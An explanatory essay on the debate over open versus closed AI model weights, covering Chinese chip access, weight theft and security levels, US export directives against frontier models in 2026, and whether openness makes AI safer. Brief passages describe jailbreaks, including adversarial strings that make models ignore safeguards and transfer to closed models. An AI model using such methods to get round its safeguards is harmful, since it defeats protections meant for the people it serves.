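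China has a seventh of America's computing power yet can stay within a few months of it, partly because of distillation and efficient engineering. Chinese companies have also been renting chips abroad, which the computing figure leaves out because it counts chips by location. Most of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came through data centres outside China, and Parekh writes that they were vital to training Kimi K3.

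That route is closing too, because since 19 November 2026 an American rule has required licences for Chinese companies' large-scale use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot usually makes a major release every six months, but people familiar with its plans said the interval could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. A six-month delay would be twice the gap Raschka measured. So restricting chips may well do more than withholding weights to keep China behind, at least for the next few years. The restrictions also give Beijing more reason to speed up work on its own chips, as experts warned in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

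The shortage of chips also limits what China could do with an American model. Khosla expects AI to do much of the world's work. That would take an enormous number of chips to run the models as well as to train them, and China would not get those chips from published weights.

### Whose models the world uses

Khosla wants AI to spread Western values as well as American power. Andreessen's firm, a16z, argues that keeping American models closed has hindered both. Its *Ben Horowitz* (2026), the summary of an interview with the firm's other founder, blames the Biden administration for playing "Manhattan Project with closed models" while China took over open source. It adds that a model's weights encode values, which will shape what billions of devices tell people about free speech or the Tiananmen Square massacre.

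The claim about China taking over open source is largely true. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) lists the most important open-weight releases since 2023. The four from 2023 came from Meta and the French company Mistral, while all four from 2026 came from Chinese companies. American businesses also use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said its customer-service chatbot runs on Alibaba's Qwen, as Gordon (2026) noted in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*.

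Washington is less clearly to blame. The Biden administration never banned open releases, and Meta published Llama 3.1 while Biden was president. American companies mostly kept their best models closed because they make money by selling access to them. But the kind of ban Khosla wanted would have made the problem worse. If American companies could publish only models that were a generation old, say six months, anyone looking for the best free model today would still choose Kimi, which is three months behind the frontier.

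It is uncertain how much influence this gives China. A chatbot that handles refunds for Airbnb rarely has to discuss political topics such as Tiananmen Square. Anyone who downloads a model can also retrain it, so a foreign company that dislikes the values in a Chinese model can try to change them. But American models can be retrained too, and if a model's values are easy to remove, a16z has less reason to hope that open American models would spread democratic ones. A country can still gain influence in a more ordinary way, when developers around the world get used to its models and build their products on them.

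### The argument in 2026

Khosla still sees AI as a race with China. In March 2026 he told Fortune that he mostly agreed with President Trump's approach to AI, but with little else Trump did. "I happen to like democracy over the Chinese system," he said, as Gordon reports.

According to Constantin, when Kimi K3 came out that July, Khosla blamed American immigration policy, while Trump's adviser David Sacks warned about American regulation. Khosla's explanation fits badly with the premise he relied on in 2024. If China is catching up because the United States turns away talented engineers, then closing American models addresses only part of the problem, perhaps a small part.

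By that summer, the dispute in Washington was over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Officials debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla, which supports open source.

Khosla had lobbied for a ban to keep American models out of Chinese hands, but the new ban would have stopped Americans from using Chinese models. A person could support either ban without the other. Someone who wants American companies to publish their models freely might still worry about American hospitals or banks depending on Chinese ones. A ban on Chinese models would not slow the laboratories that make them, and businesses in other countries could keep using them.

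## Andreessen's reply on lab security, nationalisation and free development

Withholding a model protects it only if nobody can steal it. Andreessen doubted that American companies could prevent theft, and he built his long post of 3 March around that doubt. He accepted Khosla's comparison for the sake of argument and followed it to a conclusion he expected Khosla to reject:

1. AI in 2024 is like atomic technology in 1943, and the danger is that the Chinese Communist Party will get hold of it.
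2. A laboratory with such a technology needs wartime security. Andreessen's list included a "rigorous security vetting and clearance process", "constant internal surveillance" and hardened buildings with armed guards around the clock.
3. Soviet spies got into even Los Alamos, the guarded site where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb.
4. OpenAI has nothing comparable. A Chinese agent could simply bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops.
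5. So the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately.

This is a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a premise by drawing an absurd conclusion from it. Andreessen rejected the conclusion in his follow-up. He opposed nationalisation "de jure or de facto", and counted government protection as de facto nationalisation. Hetzner reported that he also called people like Khosla "AI authoritarians".

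The last step of Andreessen's reductio is weak, because a government can make a private company guard its secrets without owning it. American defence contractors work this way. So did much of the Manhattan Project, where the chemical company DuPont built and ran the Hanford plutonium works under contract. Khosla took this position when he agreed that the state should both provide and require cyber protection for frontier AI.

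Schneier and Sanders (2026) seriously propose nationalisation in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that both companies have come to serve investors rather than the public, and their case is unrelated to Chinese espionage.

The argument does succeed against anyone who compares AI to the atomic bomb but is content for AI companies to be only as secure as ordinary software firms. Khosla had said nothing about security until Andreessen raised it.

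### What the atomic spies achieved

Andreessen was right about Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team there, passed the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied rougher sketches of the explosive lenses that squeezed the plutonium. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the American one.

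The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. By that estimate, the spies saved them two or three years. But the Soviet Union still needed four years after Fuchs described the design, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants. The United States kept its monopoly during those years even though secrets had leaked from its best-guarded laboratory.

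So the history does not show that security is pointless once a spy gets in. It also gives Khosla's argument little support, since the factories seem to have protected the American lead more than the secrecy did.

Theft could matter more in AI than it did with the atomic bomb, because stolen weights are the finished product, while Fuchs could smuggle out only a description of a bomb. Stealing training methods or chip designs is closer to what Fuchs did, because the thief still has to build something.

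### What thieves are known to have taken

Andreessen presented his claim that China was downloading "all American AI research and code" every night as an assumption. But his low opinion of the companies' security was sincere. Five weeks earlier, in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), he had told the economist Tyler Cowen that software companies are "very easily penetrated" and had given the same example of a cleaner with a USB stick.

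The best-documented theft came to light three days after his post. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had begun copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, and Google did not catch him until late 2023. By then he had started an AI company in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department said he took more than two thousand pages about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large models, but the charges did not concern the weights of any model.

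The New York Times reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had suffered a smaller breach early in 2023, when a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology from an employee forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The company believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and it did not tell the public or the FBI.

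These cases show that an insider could steal from Google for more than a year and that OpenAI could keep a breach quiet for longer. They fall well short of showing nightly downloads of everything. But successful spies leave few traces, so a short list of known thefts is only weak evidence that there were no others.

A different kind of evidence comes from studying the defences. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and defined five levels of security by the attackers each should stop:

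| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations, which might involve a thousand people and $1 billion |

The 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* concluded that level 5, its highest security level, was not yet achievable and that companies would need help from the national security agencies to reach it. A year later Anthropic introduced tighter protection for its weights, with more than 100 separate controls. These were meant to stop criminals and most insiders, but explicitly not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. One of the more security-conscious companies therefore did not promise to keep out a determined Chinese operation, which comes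 close to admitting that Andreessen was right about the risk.

But weak security doesn't prove theft, and the strong version of Andreessen's assumption, that Chinese developers have whatever American ones have, looks wrong. American agencies say Chinese developers went to great trouble to distil American models through resellers and proxies. A company that already held the weights could have distilled from its own copy. Chinese intelligence may still have had the weights and not shared them, or it may have stolen code and research but no weights.

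Andreessen wanted the United States to push its AI abroad, even into China, rather than restrict it. If Andreessen's assumption is right, Konrad writes, restricting models is like bolting the front door with the thieves already inside. But this comparison leaves out everyone who doesn't yet have the models. Beijing would have little reason to share stolen weights with criminals or North Korea, while an open release would reach them all. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Forbes that other people's ability to build weapons was no reason to leave "the keys in the ignition of a tank".

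### Between nationalisation and "just software"

Andreessen's policy does not fit neatly into either option he later offered, nationalised laboratories or "just software and math". He told Cowen that the state should regulate what people do with AI and not the technology itself, so a drug designed by AI would need the same official approval as any other. That rule is sensible for a drug company, which regulators can find and which wants a licence, but it does less to stop a hacker abroad.

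The Biden and Trump administrations have since tried policies between nationalisation and free development. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for the time being, but to collect evidence about their risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models and left each developer to decide whether to release one.

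By then, Andreessen's side had largely won the argument over open models in Washington. In *The State of American AI Policy*, a discussion published by a16z, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) welcomed the change and said it had been wrong to equate open source with nuclear risk. Andreessen now advises the president as a member of a council on science and technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*.

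The toughest intervention so far targeted closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, but that the government's letter gave no details. Anthropic says the example it had seen uncovered a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

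The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 law as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Officials had regularly used this power over chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

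Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, a milder measure than an export control. OpenAI began with a preview for around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI complied but said the process should not become "the long-term default".

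Neither restriction still applies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The dilemma is therefore false, since the state restricted frontier models for a few weeks without taking over the companies or treating AI as ordinary software. But those weeks also partly support the worry behind it, because a government that approves a private company's customers one at a time has some of an owner's control, and Andreessen had objected to de facto as well as legal nationalisation. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a transparent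 process based on technical facts. This middle course would be easier to defend than a secret letter.

The June order also depended on the models being closed. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm and could obey the same evening because it held the only authorised copies. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would not have affected copies other people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes more generally that developers lose control when they publish a model, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious one. The Commerce Department's rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), restricts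 the hardware but not the models.

### Whether openness makes AI safer

Andreessen had also made a positive case for open source to Cowen in January 2024. Companies once tried to protect software by hiding its code, which engineers call security through obscurity. He said the flaws stay in the code, and anyone who steals it has "a complete index of all the problems". He argued that it's better to publish the code, let many people look for flaws, and design the program to stay secure even when an attacker can read it.

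Most security engineers would agree with him about software, although making code public doesn't guarantee security. On 29 March 2024, less than four weeks after the exchange with Khosla, the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund reported a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. He had noticed that logins were taking half a second too long, and he could trace the cause because the code was open. The saboteur had also exploited that openness, gaining access by making helpful contributions to the project for more than two years.

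The argument applies less well to a model's weights than to the ordinary code around it, such as the software that serves it to users. A programmer can read a line of code and see the mistake, but nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading billions of numbers. Outsiders can still learn a lot by experimenting on the weights. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues used open-weight models to construct strings of text that made a model ignore its safeguards, and found that the same strings often worked on closed models too. Their work revealed a real weakness to the closed developers and to everyone else.

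Flaws in open-weight models are also harder to repair. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, the people running the browser are the likely victims, so they want the update. The person running an open-weight model may be the attacker, who has good reason to keep the old version. The dangers that worry Khosla and Hoffman come from what the model can do for its user, and having more people inspect the weights won't change that.

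Hoffman's objection that nobody can take back an open model fully applies here, though he limited it to large-scale harms, such as an engineered pandemic. Criminals could also use a cheap open model for lesser crimes, such as hacking. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that the model's safeguards would not stop them for long.

No developer could cut such users off. Criminals might also get into a closed model by buying access through resellers, as American agencies say Chinese developers did, but the company can close an account once it spots the abuse. Andreessen had conceded to Cowen that people were right to worry about AI-assisted hacking, but said AI would also improve the defences. That is plausible for software, which defenders can patch, but less reassuring for a pathogen, because making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than sending out an update.

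### Who would control closed AI

Andreessen's other argument was about the power of big companies, which he said on a 2023 podcast "basically want a government-protected cartel" (Fortune, 2023). He expected them to seek rules so burdensome that nobody could enter the business without "fleets of lawyers". By 2024 he counted OpenAI and Anthropic among the cartel's members, as "New Incumbents" alongside the older technology giants. He saw only Musk, startups and open source as alternatives. Such a cartel would also decide what values most AI systems follow.

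Compliance costs a small company proportionately more than a large one, so a licensing system could protect the leaders even if its designers meant well. Mike Volpi, an investor on the board of the AI company Cohere, told Forbes that the wish to lock in an early lead was a "valid" partial explanation of the big developers' behaviour. He added that they also had to answer the fears of a very large public. In June 2026 the government held back the products of two supposed members of the cartel, which it would be unlikely to do if it were protecting them. This counts against the charge in its simplest form, though case-by-case approval could still favour companies with good connections.

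Khosla's side can reply that closed models don't necessarily concentrate control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI compete for the same customers, and a business that dislikes one company's prices or the opinions in its model's answers can license a model from another. Competition authorities can also act against a real cartel even if no one publishes model weights.

This answers the worry about prices better than the worry about power. There are only four companies, all subject to the same government, which restricted two of them within a fortnight. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in an evening, regardless of their contracts. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept the model, because nobody can recall the weights. That is also what alarms Hoffman, so a policy that removes the danger also removes the protection.

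Open weights give many more people control over how a model is used, but they do much less to spread control over who builds the next one. A startup or a university can afford to retrain an existing model but not to train a frontier model from scratch. The startups that Andreessen wanted to protect from OpenAI therefore depended on Meta and a few others to keep giving their models away.
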